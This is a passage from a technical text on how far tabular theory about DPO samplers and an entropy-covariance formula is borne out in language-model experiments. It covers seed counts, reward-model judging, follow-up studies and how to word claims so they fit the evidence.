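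Three seeds are few for differences of this size. In a two-sample test at the 5% level, a gain of 2.4 points is significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 1.1 points, and a gain of 0.9 points only if it is below about 0.4. The gains over vanilla DPO, 7.4 and 5.4 points, would still be significant with standard deviations of up to about 3.3 and 2.4 points.

The results for the two baselines fit the theory less well. Shi and colleagues' mapping from algorithms to samplers assigns the uniform sampler to both vanilla and on-policy DPO, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one to beat the other. But on-policy DPO beat vanilla DPO by 5.0 points on Safe-RLHF and 4.5 on Iterative-Prompt, and both gains were larger than the further gain from the new sampler. Something the mapping ignores, most likely which responses are compared, mattered more than the factor under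 study.

The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. This is reasonable for testing a claim about optimisation, because the theorem concerns progress towards the optimum of whatever reward produced the labels. It is a weakness if the claim is that responses improved, because a method that exploits the reward model's mistakes more effectively will also win more often, and only people or an independent judge could detect that.

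The win rates are evidence that a sampler inspired by the theorem can beat common alternatives on these two data sets within three rounds. They cannot show the rate of convergence, because a win rate does not measure the distance to π\*. In the first boiling-water example with β = 1, the policy that always returns *b* would win more comparisons than the optimal policy, even though its penalised score is lower than the untrained model's.

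A tabular theorem with Bradley–Terry preferences also predicts that all three samplers end at the same policy. If the gap between them closed with longer training, that would support the explanation that they differ in speed. A persistent gap would suggest that they have different optima, which the theorem rules out. Three rounds are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

### A formula for the loss of entropy

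In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, researchers have more directly compared a tabular prediction about entropy with a language model. A policy's entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is high when the policy spreads its probability over many options. Entropy often drops sharply early in training, and the model then explores little.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the drop with a formula whose derivation takes two steps. For any softmax policy, a small change Δ*f* in the logits changes the entropy by

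$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\,\Delta f(y)\big)$$

For a table, substituting the policy gradient step ηπ(*y*)*A*(*y*), with *A* for the advantage, gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\,\pi(y)A(y)\big)$$

Cui and colleagues state the tabular assumption for both results, but only the second needs it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar formula and notes that the gradients and their inner products are much more complicated for a transformer.

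Suppose a policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If only the first earns a reward of 1, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.099η. If only the second earns it, entropy rises by 0.066η, because probability moves away from the most likely response. This prediction can fail when the first two responses share features, because shared weights then carry part of each logit change over to the other. If the inner product of their features is 1/2, rewarding only the second response raises entropy by just 0.030η, and if it is above 0.92, entropy falls.

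Cui and colleagues checked the formula on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during on-policy training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). They treated the whole response as the action, computed the covariance within the group of responses to each prompt, and plotted its average next to the change in entropy. Both started high then levelled off, and the covariance stayed positive while entropy kept falling. They write in the abstract that the values "matched exactly", but in the body they describe "highly similar dynamics". The second description is closer to what such a plot can establish, because two quantities that both shrink during training will look alike even if they don't match at each step.

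The measured quantities also differ from those in the theorem. Cui and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its length, and they averaged entropy over tokens instead of computing it for the distribution over whole responses.

The paper's better-known fit is of a different formula, $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, which relates validation performance *R* to entropy *H* using two fitted coefficients. It fits well across 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but because it is empirical, this does not support the covariance formula or the tabular assumption behind it.

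### Later checks of the formula

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and calculated rank correlations. They recorded the covariance above and its natural-gradient version, which omits the factor π(*y*), in five variants of GRPO. These included runs with one or four updates per batch, and runs trained only on tokens with positive advantages or only on the remaining tokens. The correlations with the actual fall in entropy were generally small, even with one update per batch, so reusing old samples cannot be the whole explanation.

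Jin and colleagues suspect the optimiser, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they trained with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for every weight. That is plausible, but shared weights or noise could have the same effect. Noise is a concern because a few tokens dominate the average covariance. In Cui and colleagues' first training step, the natural-gradient covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 3.1 over the top 0.2%. Those top tokens alone contribute 0.006 to the average, twice the overall figure, and negative values elsewhere cancel the excess. An estimate that depends on such large, opposing contributions can vary considerably between batches.

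A more controlled measurement could separate these causes by recording the next-token logits for a fixed set of prefixes immediately before and after an update. The vocabulary is small enough to sum over, so the covariance can be computed without sampling. If the covariance with the actual logit change fails to predict the change in entropy, the step is too large for a first-order formula. If it succeeds but the covariance with ηπ(*y*)*A*(*y*) fails, the error comes from the tabular substitution or the optimiser, and repeating the update with plain gradient descent would show which.

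*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes a step in this direction. It derives a formula for the effect of a single sampled token on entropy and compares the resulting score with measured entropy changes, but the derivation still treats the logits after each prefix as free parameters.

Most other follow-up work tests remedies based on the formula. Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that act on a small fraction of tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov drops some of these tokens from the gradient, while KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. For Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov.

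In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), KL-Cov had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the Clip-Cov run collapsed, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, found Clip-Cov useful for steadying entropy but not enough to prevent every collapse.

These results are weak evidence for or against the formula. Both remedies select tokens by the natural-gradient covariance, although the training does not use natural gradients. Selecting unusual tokens could help even if the formula predicted entropy changes poorly. A run could also collapse for reasons unrelated to the formula, however accurate its predictions.

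### Wording a claim to fit the evidence

A claim should state the policy class, the quantity measured and the conditions of the comparison. "Theory shows that this sampler trains language models faster" omits all three. "The experiments confirm the theorem" is also inadequate if the experiments measured win rates and the theorem is about δ. The example sentences below suit successive kinds of evidence, and the one for a small transformer is hypothetical.

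| Evidence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Proof for a table | "For a tabular softmax policy with exact gradients, Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1, DPO converges quadratically with the policy-guided mixture." |
| Tabular simulation | "In simulations with noisy gradients, the mixtures reduced the error of a tabular policy faster than uniform sampling until noise set a floor." |
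| Log-linear calculation | "In one log-linear example with overlapping features, the mixture's advantage near the optimum disappears once uniform sampling has its own learning rate." |
| Small transformer | "In a transformer with 1,000 possible responses, the mixture reached an error of 0.01 in fewer updates than uniform sampling, with both learning rates tuned." |
| Outcome on a language model | "After three rounds on Safe-RLHF, a sampler adapted from the theorem had a win rate 2.4 points above on-policy DPO, as judged by the reward model that labelled the data." |
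| Predicted quantity measured on a language model | "Covariance and entropy loss followed similar trends in one run on Qwen2.5-7B, but their step-by-step correlations were generally weak on Qwen2.5-Math-7B." |
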